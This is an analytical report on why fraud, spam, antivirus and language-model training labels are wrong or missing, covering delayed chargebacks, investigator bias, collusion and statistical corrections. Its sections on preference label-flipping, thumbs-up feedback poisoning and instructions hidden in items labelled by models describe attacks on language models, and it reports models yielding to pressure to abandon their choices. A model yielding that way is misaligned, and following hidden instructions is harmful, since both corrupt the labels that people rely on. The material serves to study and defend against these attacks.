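| Merchant who refunds complaints | Fraud stays legitimate, or a false fraud label never appears | The refund and often the goods | Quick refund without a return, issuer's fraud report | Refund tools: field. Effect on labels: unmeasured |
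| Fraudster exploiting slow labels | Fraud stays legitimate for months | Time, and repayments during a build-up | Late labels, a group of write-offs among linked accounts | Bust-outs: field. Deliberate use of label delays: theory |

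## When investigation outcomes become labels

Investigators write some fraud labels directly, while cardholders, fraudsters and merchants influence labels from outside the bank. An investigator decides whether a suspicious case is fraud, and the bank uses that decision to train its next model. If the case involves a card payment, a later chargeback may correct a mistake. Money laundering and accounting fraud involve no cardholder who could file a dispute, so the investigator's decision may be the only label the case gets.

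### From alert to label

*Streaming Active Learning Strategies for Real-Life Credit Card Fraud Detection* (Carcillo, Le Borgne and colleagues, 2018) describes the process using data and operating constraints from the payments company Worldline. Each day a model scores the new transactions and raises 100 alerts. Investigators contact the cardholders and find out which transactions were fraudulent. One model trains on these recent answers and another on older transactions whose labels have had time to settle. The system combines their scores.

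The 100 daily alerts have to both stop fraud and supply labels for future models, and these aims conflict. About 0.2% of the transactions were fraudulent, so 100 random checks a day would find one fraud every five days on average. Carcillo and colleagues conclude that choosing every check at random is impractical for any real system. Checking the riskiest transactions finds far more fraud, but the bank learns little about the transactions its model scores as low-risk. *Consistency of Selection Strategies for Fraud Detection* (2025) describes the same trade-off for insurance claims and warns that a model may never learn the right answer if it selects the cases to be investigated.

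Some investigations end without a clear answer. *Explainable AML Triage with LLMs* (2026) gives money-laundering alerts one of three outcomes: dismiss, monitor or escalate. Public datasets usually record only whether a case was suspicious, so the study uses a model's score to decide which borderline alerts count as "monitor". A bank has the opposite problem when it must fit three outcomes into two labels. If it labels monitored cases as legitimate, it trains its model to treat customers it was still watching as cleared.

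### How unopened cases become "legitimate"

A training set with only two labels can give the same one to cases about which the bank knows very different things.

| What happened | What the bank knows | Usual label |
|---|---|---|
| Investigator confirmed fraud | There is evidence of fraud | Fraud |
| Investigator found an innocent explanation | There is evidence of a legitimate payment | Legitimate |
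| Investigator closed the case for lack of evidence | The question is still open | Legitimate |
| Software removed the alert from the queue | Nobody looked | Legitimate |
| The payment never raised an alert | Nobody looked | Legitimate |

The fourth row comes from a common way of saving investigators' time. In *Anti-Money Laundering Alert Optimization Using Machine Learning with Graphs* (2021), fixed rules raise the alerts and a model then scores them. The bank can use the scores to order the queue or to remove low-scoring alerts. If it labels the removed alerts as legitimate, the next version of the model will learn to give similar alerts low scores, and those will also go uninvestigated.

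Labelling unopened cases as legitimate can be correct for nearly all of them and still mislabel most frauds. Suppose a bank has 100,000 payments a day, 200 of them fraudulent, and its investigators open 100 cases and confirm 60 frauds. The 99,900 unopened payments contain the other 140 frauds, so the label "legitimate" is correct for 99.86% of them. This is a reasonable argument for the default, and Carcillo and colleagues cite it and test methods that add some unopened transactions to the training data as genuine. Until other evidence arrives, however, the default mislabels 140 of the 200 frauds, an ε10 of 70%.

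The missed frauds also differ from the confirmed ones, because a fraud that gets a low score has almost no chance of being confirmed. *Fraud Detection via Bayesian Positive-Unlabeled Learning with Gaussian Processes and Multilayer Networks* makes the simplifying assumption that every fraud is equally likely to go unrecorded, which does not hold here.

Uneven confirmation rates can lead a bank to choose the wrong model. In the simulated payments of *KONTOGRAPH* (2026), a study of money-laundering detection, only 14.5% of criminal payments get a confirmed label, and evasive schemes get one at about half the rate of standard schemes. In a hypothetical example with confirmation rates of 16% for standard schemes and 8% for evasive ones, detector A finds 80 standard and 20 evasive criminal payments, and detector B finds 50 and 60. B finds more in total, 110 compared with 100, but only about 13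 of its payments have confirmed labels, compared with about 14 of A's.

Medical researchers have studied the same problem since at least 1983 under the name verification bias, according to *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026). If only some patients get a definitive test after a first test, estimates of the first test's accuracy can be wrong. Doctors may also order the definitive test for a reason that isn't in the model's data, just as an investigator may open a case after a tip from a colleague. Such unrecorded reasons make it harder to correct for selection statistically.

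### Thieves who were left active

Frauds that investigators missed are hard to count in real data. *Argo-Bench* avoids this problem by simulating a food delivery platform, where it is known which couriers steal orders. In the first half of the simulated year, the platform's automated risk engine warned 659 couriers and later deactivated some of them.

| | Thieves | Not thieves | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
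| Deactivated | 199 | 4 | 203 |
| Left active | 254 | 202 | 456 |
| Total | 453 | 206 | 659 |

The engine caught 199 of the 453 thieves, or 44%. Of the couriers it deactivated, 98% were thieves, but so were 56% of those it left active. Labelling the active couriers as honest would therefore have been wrong for most of them.

The 44% covers only thieves who received a warning, and including any who didn't would lower the figure. Another task in the same simulated world counts 1,795 couriers who stole orders over the full year.

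As described earlier, GPT-6 Astra included these past decisions in its labels. It then had to review 308 still-active couriers who had received their first warning in the second half of the year. Of these, 78 were thieves it was supposed to catch. The agent acted against only one courier, who was not among the 78. It had also applied cost thresholds and eligibility rules, so the labels may not explain the whole failure.

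A model trained on such decisions learns which thieves the engine tends to catch. If the engine deactivates couriers after a burst of complaints, for example, a thief who steals once a fortnight stays active and gets the label "honest". The model learns that bursts of complaints indicate theft and that occasional complaints do not. It is then applied to the couriers who are still active, after the engine has already removed most of the obvious thieves.

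The holdout AUC of 0.932 did not reveal this because the holdout labels came from the same decisions. Based on the table, a model that copied the engine's 659 decisions exactly would have an AUC of 1 against those decisions but only 0.71 against the truth. Testing on later months does not help if the same engine labels them.

The warehouse contained better evidence. When the same model received a shorter prompt that did not point to the engine's history, it compared delivery records with the buildings the orders were meant for. It deactivated 65 couriers, including 40 of the 78 thieves. The other 25 had committed offences outside the task. Across 47 combinations of model and effort level, the mean score was 8.8 with the longer prompt and 32.0 with the shorter one. The prompts differed in three ways and each combination ran only once per prompt, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect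 of the labels.

### Frauds that come to light later

A later ban can suggest that an earlier "legitimate" label was wrong. *Combating Organized Platform Abuse* (He and Loh, 2026) describes credit card fraud on the Southeast Asian platform Grab in the first half of 2025. Attackers used stolen cards to add money to fake accounts, then spent it with colluding merchants. The paper's detector looks for merchants with an unusually high share of customers on suspicious devices. On one day it flagged 466 users, but only 81 of them were on the police list of confirmed fraudsters, an apparent precision of 17%.

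The police list stopped growing partway through the incident, so He and Loh took a random sample of 20 from the 385 flagged users who were not on it and checked what had happened to them about 15 months later. Grab had deactivated all 20, and the case notes were consistent with payment fraud. Allowing for the small sample, they estimate that at least 87% of the flagged users were fraudsters. On that estimate, a model trained on labels from the police list would have treated at least 327 fraudulent accounts as legitimate, about four times as many as were labelled correctly.

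Both researchers work for Grab and were testing their own method, and their check relies on later decisions by the same company. Many of the bans belonged to later fraud cases. The researchers attribute this to slow enforcement, but some of the accounts may have become fraudulent after the day in question. The sample is still good evidence that absence from the police list was a poor indicator of whether an account was honest.

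Corporate fraud can stay hidden for much longer. *Corporate Fraud Detection in Rich-yet-Noisy Financial Graph* covers 18 years of records from listed Chinese companies and compares the year of each violation with the year regulators declared it. Regulators declared only about 30% of the frauds in the year they occurred. On the main board, the largest of the three markets studied, half of the frauds went undetected for at least two years, and the longest delay was 16 years.

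Only 2.2% of the declared frauds took more than eight years to come to light. The researchers therefore trust a "non-fraud" label in their test data only if it is at least eight years old, but they leave the training data unfiltered. The main-board data have about one fraud record for every seven non-fraud records. At that ratio, roughly 9% of "non-fraud" labels would be wrong at the end of the year they describe, compared with 0.3% eight years later.

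The true figure after eight years is probably higher than 2.2%, because that figure leaves out frauds that regulators never declared, and violations from the last few years of the data had less than eight years to surface. The rule also makes the test less representative, because the non-fraud cases are all old while the frauds can come from any year. A model could score well partly by recognising which period a company's accounts come from.

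### Quotas and visible scores

Even when investigators open the right cases, their working conditions can affect the labels. Suppose an investigator has eight hours to close 40 alerts, 10 of which are real frauds. Closing an alert as legitimate takes 6 minutes and documenting a fraud takes 45, so handling all 40 correctly would take ten and a half hours. To meet the quota, the investigator can document only six frauds and has to close the other four as legitimate. Those four will probably be the hardest to prove, so the model will learn to overlook frauds that are hard to prove in particular.

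Reviews can go badly wrong under this kind of pressure, as an enforcement case against the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase shows. The New York State Department of Financial Services (NYDFS, 2023) found that a substantial backlog of unreviewed monitoring alerts had overwhelmed the company's compliance system by the end of 2021. The legal publisher JD Supra puts the backlog at more than 100,000 alerts and reports that Coinbase hired over a thousand contractors to "burn through" it. More than half of some 73,000 alerts cleared by three contractors failed a later quality check, and one of the three failed on 96% of the alerts sampled.

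The law firm White & Case's *New York State Department of Financial Services and Coinbase reach $100 Million* lists insufficient training and an inadequate system for auditing the contractors' work among the causes. These failures could have happened without anyone lying. The failure rate is not an estimate of ε10, because a review can fail a quality check for poor documentation even when its conclusion is correct. But a company that trained a model on closures like these would have little reason to trust the "legitimate" labels.

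Showing investigators the model's score can create label errors that make the model look more accurate than it is. Suppose 200 of 1,000 reviewed cases are unclear. The model is right on 90% of the clear cases and 60% of the unclear ones, so its true accuracy is 84%. If investigators judge the clear cases correctly but follow the score whenever they are unsure, the model will appear right on all 200 unclear cases, and its measured accuracy will be 92%. The 80 unclear cases it got wrong will enter the next model's training data with false labels. Hiding the score until the investigator has recorded a first opinion would avoid this, though the investigator would still know that something had triggered an alert.

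### Bribed investigators and coached suspects

A bribed investigator who closes a fraud ring's case as legitimate releases the money and also adds a false label to the training data, without tampering with the database. The bank will tend to trust that label because it appears to come from a careful review.

A few such labels may be enough to create a blind spot. At 100 alerts a day, investigators produce 3,000 labels in 30 days. If one investigator falsely closes 30 cases, only 1% of the labels will be wrong. But if those 30 cases all involve an unusual kind of purchase that the ring uses, and that kind caused only 40 alerts that month, 75% of its labels will be false. A model that trains mainly on recent alerts, like one of the two that Carcillo and colleagues describe, would be especially vulnerable.

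A bribed investigator can falsify only the cases he or she handles, so assigning cases at random makes the attack harder. If ten investigators share the work equally, the bribed one would receive about 4 of the ring's 40 cases. A team leader who can reassign cases or overrule colleagues would have much more influence. Victims of card fraud may also report the thefts later, which would expose the false closures, but this is less likely in money laundering.

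Criminals can also get false labels from honest investigators by learning what persuades them to close a case. A thief who has taken over a victim's phone number can reply "yes" when the bank asks whether a payment was genuine. A money launderer whose alert was closed after he sent an invoice can prepare invoices for all his later transfers. If the bank trains its model on these closures, the model learns to treat similar transfers as safe.

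A second investigator who sees the same invoice will probably reach the same wrong conclusion. To correct the label, the bank needs evidence from someone other than the suspect. For example, it could ask the company named on the invoice whether it delivered the goods.

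## Labels supplied by annotators, users and other models

A bank employs its investigators and can look up who closed each case. Developers of spam filters, antivirus software and language models often get labels from strangers, such as crowd workers or users who click a button, or from other companies and models. These labels usually arrive faster than chargebacks and are easier to falsify.

### Crowd workers and contractors

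*Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels* (2024) distinguishes spammers, who answer at random to save effort, from adversaries, who give wrong answers on purpose. The available figures mostly describe careless work.

*Brexit Means Brexit* (2026) paid eight workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small tasks, to label each Reddit post. In the first two batches of 1,000 posts, agreement between workers was 0.746 and 0.710, below the expected 0.7975. The researchers found several prolific workers who had not read the text. The study admitted only workers with at least 1,000 completed tasks and an approval rate of 98% or more, but many employers avoid rejecting bad work because they fear retaliation on review sites. An approval rate therefore has the same weakness as a payment's default label, since work that nobody rejects counts as good.

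*Are LLMs Better than Reported?* (2024) reports that 1,163 of 2,363 submissions (49.2%) were rejected, although workers needed a 97% approval rate to take part. Common reasons were missing explanations and obvious copying. Approved submissions took 3 minutes on average and all submissions 2 minutes 20 seconds, which implies about 1 minute 40 seconds for the rejected ones. A worker can choose the right label and skip the explanation, so the rejection rate isn't an error rate. Even if every rejected worker had guessed between the task's two labels, only about a quarter of all the labels would have been wrong.

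Majority voting corrects independent mistakes well. If three workers label each item and each is wrong 10% of the time, the majority is wrong on only 2.8% of items. Colluding workers can defeat majority voting by agreeing on the same false answer. If 10 of 100 workers collude and the platform assigns three workers to each item at random, about 2.6% of items will have at least two colluders. But where workers choose their own tasks, the colluders can all choose the items they want to falsify. Workers who paste in answers from the same chatbot can also agree on a wrong label without colluding. *Evaluating LLM-Contaminated Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* (2025) uses simulated crowds to test ways of detecting unreliable workers like these.

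A company that collects or processes labels could change them without involving any workers. *LLM Misalignment via Adversarial RLHF Platforms* (2025) proposes an attack in which a training platform finds the examples on a chosen topic and reverses their labels. Dey and Islam note that crowdsourcing gives a third party control over the labels but not the data, and the FLIP backdoor requires only control over the labels.

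Asking workers to explain their labels may not expose such changes. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, asked 50 people to choose the better of two chatbot answers and then justify the choice. Four times per person, the justification page showed the rejected answer as the chosen one. Participants missed 91% of these swaps, and some praised details that appeared only in the answer they had rejected. The swaps would have been easier to notice if participants could have seen both answers side by side while justifying their choice.

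### "Not spam" reports and the Gmail filter

A spammer who controls many e-mail accounts can send spam to them and mark it as "not spam". Suppose users report 1,000 similar messages, 900 as spam and 100 as not spam. If the spammer adds 900 false "not spam" reports, the share labelled spam falls from 90% to 47%.

Bursztein (2018), of Google, wrote in *Attacks against machine learning* that some of the most advanced spammer groups regularly reported massive amounts of spam as "not spam" to mislead Gmail's filter. He counted at least four large-scale attempts between late November 2017 and early 2018. This is stronger evidence of intent than anything in the payment surveys, because a spammer benefits from a false report only through its effect on the filter. But Bursztein does not say how many false reports were made or how much spam got through as a result.

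The attacker's main cost is accounts. If the filter counts only a few reports from each user, the attacker needs more accounts, and Bursztein describes busy black markets in accounts and internet addresses. Limiting reports per user therefore makes false labels more expensive but doesn't prevent them.

False reports can also harm legitimate senders and businesses. Bursztein calls this "feedback weaponization" and cites the thousands of one-star ratings that users of the forum 4chan left for CNN's app in 2017. He also shows a black-market post about using Google to take out a competitor. A system trained on app ratings would also learn from the ratings left by such a campaign, though app ratings are not necessarily used as training labels.

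An attacker can sometimes get the same result from honest reports. If the attacker sends spam full of words from ordinary business letters, recipients will correctly label it as spam. A filter that learns from those labels may start to block ordinary business letters.

### Labels copied between antivirus companies

Antivirus companies share suspicious files and their verdicts on them, so one company's false label can spread to others. Kalkuhl (2010), an analyst at Kaspersky Lab, described a test by a German computer magazine. The magazine created a harmless file, had Kaspersky add a false detection for it, and uploaded it to VirusTotal, a service that runs files through many companies' scanners. Some months later, more than 20 scanners flagged the file.

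Kaspersky later ran a larger test with harmless files. According to Reuters, there were ten files, and as many as 14 companies had flagged all of them within a week and a half. Kaspersky Lab (2015) says that there were 20 files and that it published the results and gave the samples to the media. In Securelist's *Cascading false positives*, Kalkuhl and an analyst from the rival company ESET agreed that false positives could cascade from one company to another. KrebsOnSecurity (2015) reported a similar test by Dr.Web, another Russian company. Dr.Web sent two slightly modified clean files to a testing laboratory and never flagged them itself, but a week later half of the antivirus products flagged them.

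In August 2015, Reuters reported that two anonymous former employees had accused Kaspersky of secretly tricking rivals for more than ten years into flagging good files, partly to punish companies that copied its work. In one alleged technique, staff inserted malicious code into a common file and sent it to VirusTotal anonymously. Rivals' software would flag the altered file and might then flag the clean original because the two looked similar. Kaspersky denied running such a campaign, called the accusations "meritless and simply false", and said that unknown attackers had targeted it in the same way in 2012. Dr.Web's chief executive doubted the accusations.

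A Microsoft research director told Reuters that in March 2013 his company's software had quarantined legitimate printer code because it resembled a doctored copy. His team then found thousands of good files that someone had altered to look malicious. Reuters had no evidence linking Kaspersky to the printer case.

These cases show why agreement between sources can be misleading. If fourteen companies flag the same file because they all copied one verdict, their agreement is no stronger evidence than that verdict alone. Banks that buy shared lists of suspicious cards or merchants have the same problem if the list doesn't record who made each accusation.

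### How a preference trains a language model

Developers of language models collect labels by asking people which of two answers to the same prompt is better. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), they use these labels to train a reward model, which gives each answer a score r. The difference between two scores determines the estimated probability that people prefer answer A:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B))).

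Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as likely as possible. The developer then trains the language model to write answers that score highly, with a penalty for moving too far from its original behaviour.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the reward model and replaces its score r with β log(π/π_ref), where π is the probability that the model in training gives to the answer, π_ref is the probability that the original model gave to it, and β is a constant. Training on a label that ranks A above B therefore makes A more probable relative to B. Kusaka, Saito and colleagues note in *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment* (2025) that RLHF and DPO have the same optimal result in theory.

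If A's score is 1 point higher than B's, A has a 73% chance of winning. A label in favour of A then pushes the scores further apart with a strength of 0.27 (100% minus 73%), while a false label in favour of B pushes them together with a strength of 0.73. The false label has more influence because it contradicts what the model has learned.

### Flipped preferences

Random flips reduce the gap between scores long before they change the order, as the observed-rate formula predicts. If 90% of people prefer A and someone flips 16% of the labels, A still wins 77% of the recorded comparisons, but the score gap that best fits the labels falls from 2.2 to 1.2.

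Wu found a similar pattern in HH-RLHF, a public dataset of human preferences. The average score gap halved at a flip rate of about 16% in a reward model with 86 million parameters, and at about 33% in one with 2 billion. Accuracy, the share of pairs in which the reward model preferred the right answer, hardly changed at low flip rates, falling by 0.9 percentage points with 10% of labels flipped.

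When Wu flipped the 30% of pairs with the smallest score gaps, the smaller model reversed 40% of its preferences, compared with 23% when he flipped the 30% with the largest gaps. Flipping half of all labels at random reversed 44%. An attacker might therefore do best to falsify close calls, which a reviewer would also find hardest to prove wrong.

Wu also used corrupted versions of the smaller model to choose the best of up to 64 answers to each of 200 prompts. When half the labels were flipped, the chosen answers were no better than random ones, because such labels contain no information. But the scores that model gave its chosen answers kept rising as it had more answers to choose from, so a developer who looked only at those scores would have seen steady improvement.

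Preference datasets also contain many doubtful labels without any attack. Wu's participants agreed with the existing HH-RLHF labels only 56.1% of the time. *RLTHF* (2025) reversed 25% of the labels in HH-RLHF and 20% in another dataset because a model disagreed with them, and training on the reversed labels gave better results. This suggests that the reversals corrected more labels than they spoiled, though some of the original labels may have been right. Labels flipped by an attacker could easily go unnoticed among so many disagreements.

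### How few flips does an attacker need?

In the example above, the correct label pushed with a strength of 0.27 and the false one pushed in the opposite direction with a strength of 0.73. The two strengths always add up to 1, so flipping a label changes the total push by the same amount at every stage of training. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026) proves this for DPO with a simplified model whose scores are linear in fixed features of the answers.

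The attacker can therefore calculate the effect of each flip in advance and look for a set of flips that leads to a chosen model. If the correct labels push away from that model with a total strength of G, the attacker needs at least G/(2β) flips. For example, if β is 0.1 and G is 20, the attacker needs at least 100 flips. There may be no set of flips that works.

Kusaka and colleagues consider a hostile annotator who can change labels but not answers. They show how to replace one set of label flips with a smaller set that has the same effect. For example, if a reward model uses only the length of each answer, flipping one pair whose lengths differ by 100 words has the same effect as flipping ten pairs whose lengths differ by 10 words. This method can remove the most flips when a dataset has many more comparisons than the reward model has features. They assume the attacker can change the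 probability of each label continuously, whereas a real annotator must choose A or B.

*Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026) proposes a defence that removes the K preference pairs whose labels could do the most damage if flipped, where K is the largest number of flips the defender expects. The defender does not have to identify the false labels, but the method also discards correct ones, and its guarantees depend on the same simplified type of model.

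### Thumbs-up from an ordinary user

Users of a chatbot can also supply preference labels by giving its answers a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) shows how an attacker can use these votes to teach the model false statements, even though users cannot write its answers. The attacker asks the model to flip a coin and give a true statement for heads or a false one for tails, then upvotes false statements and downvotes true ones.

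Most experiments used Zephyr-7B-beta, an open model with 7 billion parameters, and KTO, a training method that learns from individual upvotes and downvotes. In the main tests, the attacker supplied 10% of the 2,000 feedback examples.

| What the attacker taught | Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| An invented animal, the "wag", exists | Choice of two answers | 5% | 65% |
| False financial news | Choice of two answers | 34% | 80.7% |
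| Code that skips a security check | Open-ended coding tasks | Not stated | 60% |

The 65% came from an attack that added the question "What is a Wag?" to the coin-flip prompt. Without the question, the figure was 51%. Scores on a general knowledge test stayed about the same, so that test would not have revealed the attack.

Adding honest feedback did surprisingly little to reduce the effect of the false news. With 100 poisoned examples among 10,000 ordinary ones, the model still chose the false news 73% of the time. Hillel and colleagues suggest that the ordinary feedback concerned other subjects and so did not counteract the false claim. This would also fit the theory of Yang and colleagues, in which the number of flips depends on how strongly the correct labels count against the attacker's target, so more data helps only if some of it concerns that target.

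The attack was much weaker in other tests. When the model had to answer in its own words, the invented facts and false news had no effect with datasets of up to 5,000 examples, even when 40% were poisoned. With 5,000 poisoned examples out of 10,000, the false content appeared in 16% of answers. Under DPO, Hillel and colleagues report effects of 11% in the two-answer test and 5% in open-ended answers. They call these results "comparable" to those for KTO, but both figures are far below 51% or 65%.

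The experiments used simulated users and did not test a commercial chatbot, whose developer may filter feedback or limit how much one account can contribute. Still, one determined person could cast 200 votes. The votes are also hard to prove false, because a thumbs-up records only that a user liked an answer.

### When a model writes the labels

Many developers now use a language model as the annotator. In *How Far Did They Go?* (2026), a 70-billion-parameter Llama model labelled persuasive tactics in online comments. Its accuracy was 94.7% measured against one human rater and 96.0% against another. The researchers treat these figures as an upper bound because they had used the same test comments to revise the label definitions.

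A 5% error rate can do more damage when one model writes all the labels than when 100 annotators do. Annotators who each make different mistakes will spread their errors across many kinds of cases, while a model tends to repeat the same mistake on similar cases. In a set of 100,000 labels, all 5,000 errors could fall in one group of 10,000, making half of that group's labels wrong. A model trained on these labels could then rank that group's risk incorrectly relative to other groups.

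Labelling with several models helps if their errors differ. *INFUSE* (2026), a test of whether hidden instructions change the behaviour of AI agents, compared model-written labels with human ones on 219 items. It measured agreement with kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. A committee of models scored 0.918 against the human consensus, while the humans scored 0.851 against one another. GPT-4o-mini alone scored 0.527 and reported fewer successful attacks than the humans did. *INFUSE* also used human labels because agreement between models would not reveal a bias they all shared.

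Shared biases can come from the training methods described above. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) notes that training on human preferences can make models favour answers in certain styles or list positions, and that these habits carry over into the labels they write. The wording of the request may also affect the labels. *Two Wrongs, No Right* (2026) tests whether models favour socially acceptable labels by giving them the same texts with different instructions, one of which tells the model that it is deeply committed to safety and fairness.

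Asking a model to confirm its label is an unreliable check. Wu told fifteen models that they had chosen the answer they had rejected. Nine accepted this at most 1.5% of the time, but the other six accepted it between 4.1% and 33% of the time. When he pressed models to abandon a choice they had made, thirteen of them gave in at a median rate of 91.4%. Many of these models are old, and newer ones may resist better, but a reviewer should still avoid suggesting an answer.

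An outsider can also put instructions to the model inside the item it is labelling. *Too Easily Fooled?* (2025) placed a line before multiple-choice questions telling the model to skip the question and give a particular answer, and it warns that students could hide similar lines in homework. If a bank used a model to close alerts, a money launderer could try the same thing in an invoice or a payment reference. The launderer could copy an instruction that works into thousands of documents, and so get far more alerts closed than one bribed investigator could close.

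### How these labels compare with chargebacks

| Source | Cost of a false label | Time until it enters the data | Trace left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chargeback | A purchase, filing time and the risk of losing the account | Usually weeks or months | Cardholder, payment and reason code |
| Crowd worker | The risk of losing pay or access to tasks | As soon as the worker submits it | Worker account and other workers' answers |
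| User report or vote | A click, plus new accounts if there are limits | Immediate | User account, which may be fake or stolen |
| Verdict copied from another company | One uploaded file | About a week or more in the antivirus tests | Original source, if anyone recorded it |
| Model-written label | Text hidden in the item | Immediate | Item, prompt and model version, if stored |

Kusaka and colleagues count flipped labels and leave out wages and the price of accounts, so an exact comparison in money is not possible. But a careless or hostile crowd worker may be paid for a false label, whereas on Dhama's illustrative numbers a cardholder who files a false dispute loses $135 on average if detection works well.

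Fast labels also let an attacker see sooner whether an attack is working. A spammer can send a test message after the filter's next update, while a fraud ring may wait months for its disputes to affect a bank's model. Fast labels help the defender too, who can ask another worker to label a suspicious item the same day.

Model-written labels are the easiest to replace once someone finds the fault. A developer who has kept the items can correct the prompt or change the model, then label all 100,000 again. A bank that discovers a group of false disputes has to investigate each one, and some of the cardholders will continue to lie about them.

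## Handling labels that arrive late or never

A bank that trains a fraud model today has few labels for last week's payments and will never get most of the labels for payments it declined. It can wait for more labels, adjust for the missing ones statistically, or collect some of them by approving a few payments it would normally decline.

### When to train

In his paper on label recovery, Dhama assumes that the share of fraud labels that have arrived after d days is 1 − e^(−0.03d), which means that about 3% of the remaining labels arrive each day. This curve is close to the delays that Ant International measured. For 1,000 frauds that victims or banks will eventually report, it gives these figures:

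| Days waited | Labels arrived | Labels still missing |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 18.9% | 811 |
| 23 | 49.8% | 502 |
| 30 | 59.3% | 407 |
| 60 | 83.5% | 165 |
| 90 | 93.3% | 67 |
| 120 | 97.3% | 27 |

If the bank treats payments without a report as legitimate, the last column shows how many frauds are mislabeled because of delay alone. Waiting 60 days instead of 30 removes 242 of these errors, but waiting 120 days instead of 90 removes only 40.

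Waiting for labels also delays the model's response to new kinds of fraud. If thieves start a scheme that costs a bank €1,000 a day, and the bank trains only on payments at least 90 days old, it will lose €90,000 before the scheme enters its training data. With a 30-day wait, it would lose €30,000. The labels available after 30 days may be enough to detect the scheme. If half the payments that fit the scheme are thefts, about 30% of them will have a fraud label by then, which is still clearly above the rate for ordinary payments.

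Late labels do more harm when a training set mixes payments of different ages. Suppose a new merchant has a true fraud rate of 1% and has been trading for 20 days, while an older merchant has a rate of 0.5% and a full year of payments. On the curve above, only about 25% of the new merchant's fraud labels have arrived, compared with 91% of the older merchant's. The observed rates are 0.25% and 0.45%, so the riskier merchant looks safer.

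A bank does not have to choose a single delay, because it can combine models trained on recent and older labels, as Worldline does.

### Weighting the labels that have arrived

Another option is to weight each label that has arrived so that it also represents similar labels that have not. This method, called inverse-propensity weighting, gives each case a weight of one divided by the probability that its label is observed. It originated in survey statistics in the 1950s.

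The earlier example of two customer groups shows how it works. Each group made 10,000 payments, and the bank trains after 30 days.

| Group | Fraud labels so far | Probability of arrival by day 30 | Weight | Estimated frauds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slower | 60 | 30% | 3.33 | 200 |
| Faster | 120 | 80% | 1.25 | 150 |

The unweighted labels made the slower group look half as risky as the faster one, and the weights correct the risk ranking. In training, the bank counts each recorded fraud in the slower group as 3.33 frauds and subtracts the extra 2.33 from the group's count of legitimate payments, so the total stays at 10,000.

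The estimate for the slower group is also less certain. If labels arrive independently, chance alone would typically move it by about 22 frauds in either direction, compared with about 6 for the faster group. An error in the assumed probability that a label has arrived can change the estimate more. If the bank believed that 45% of the slower group's labels had arrived, it would estimate 133 frauds, and that group would again look safer than the faster one.

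Small banks have too few frauds to estimate these probabilities well. Dhama gives the example of a regional bank that appears to report 15% of its frauds, which implies a weight of 6.7. He pulls the estimate towards the network average of 60%, giving 45% and a weight of 2.2. The smaller weight prevents a few labels from dominating the results. But if the bank really reports 15 of every 100 frauds, the new weight raises the count to only 33.

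### Dhama's estimator for declined, unreported and late labels

Delay is only one reason for a missing label, since the bank may also have declined the payment or never received a report. If e is the probability that the bank approves a fraud, r the probability that someone then reports it, and p the probability that the report arrives in time, the probability of observing the label is

q = e × r × p.

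For the 10,000 frauds in Dhama's earlier example, q is 0.6 × 0.667 × 0.625, or 25%. Each of the 2,500 labels that arrive therefore represents four frauds. Giving every label a weight of 4 would correct the total but not the mix of frauds, so Dhama estimates the three probabilities separately for different kinds of payment and different issuers.

He combines the weights with an outcome model, which predicts the probability of fraud, f(x), for every payment, with or without a label. In its simplest form, the estimate for a payment is

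- f(x), if the payment has no label, and
- f(x) + (label − f(x)) / q, if it has one, where the label is 1 for fraud and 0 for legitimate.

In a hypothetical group of similar payments, half are fraudulent. Investigators establish the truth for a random 60% of the group, and the outcome model predicts a fraud rate of 40%. Payments without a label get 0.40, those labelled fraud get 1.40, and those labelled legitimate get −0.27. The average is 0.50, the true fraud rate, even though the outcome model was wrong.

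| Outcome model's prediction | Assumed probability of a label | Estimated fraud rate |
|---|---|---|
| 40% (wrong) | 60% (right) | 50% |
| 50% (right) | 80% (wrong) | 50% |
| 40% (wrong) | 80% (wrong) | 47.5% |

The average stays accurate if either the prediction or the probability is wrong, but not both. Values such as 1.40 are not probabilities, so Dhama fits a final model to them and uses its smoother output as "pseudo-labels" to train the bank's fraud model.

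The full version is called the Sequential Triply Robust Estimator. It predicts the outcome separately before approval, after approval and after a report, because the bank may learn something at each stage, such as whether the buyer passed an identity check. At each stage, either the probability or the corresponding predictions must be right. This helps a bank that knows its approval rules and can measure delays but knows little about which frauds go unreported.

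### Where the estimator fails

The estimator assumes that fraudulent and legitimate payments with the same recorded features are equally likely to get a report. That can be true when investigators check cases at random, but it is false for chargebacks, because people mostly report payments they believe are fraudulent.

A bank that follows Dhama's instructions literally would greatly overestimate its fraud rate. He says to estimate r from all approved payments, according to whether each one eventually got a fraud report. In his example, 2,500 of a million payments have a label by training time, so q would be 0.25% and each label would get a weight of 400. The 2,300 correct fraud labels would then count as 920,000 frauds, a fraud rate of 92% when the true rate is 1%.

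The method requires the probability that a fraud gets reported, which is 66.7% in the example. A bank cannot learn this from reports alone, because an unreported fraud looks the same as a legitimate payment. The bank needs other evidence, such as an audit of payments that nobody disputed.

Weighting cannot help when the bank always declines a certain kind of payment, because e is zero and there are no labels to weight. Dhama acknowledges this and says that such payments get pseudo-labels that come only from the outcome model. If that model learned from the bank's past labels, its mistakes about these payments will carry over to the next fraud model.

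Information missing from the recorded features can also bias the estimator. If an issuer declines payments because of an internal alert that the card network cannot see, those payments are riskier than their recorded features suggest, and the estimator will understate fraud among them.

The paper, a preprint, proves theorems and illustrates them with assumed parameters, but it does not test the estimator on real or simulated transactions. Dhama suggests repeating the estimate with different waiting times as one check, since a good correction for delay should give about the same fraud rate after 30 days as after 90. This check would not reveal a mistake in the reporting probability, which could distort both estimates equally.

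### Correcting labels that arrive but are wrong

Dhama also corrects for false labels, using the formula

corrected label = (observed label − ε01) / (1 − ε10 − ε01).

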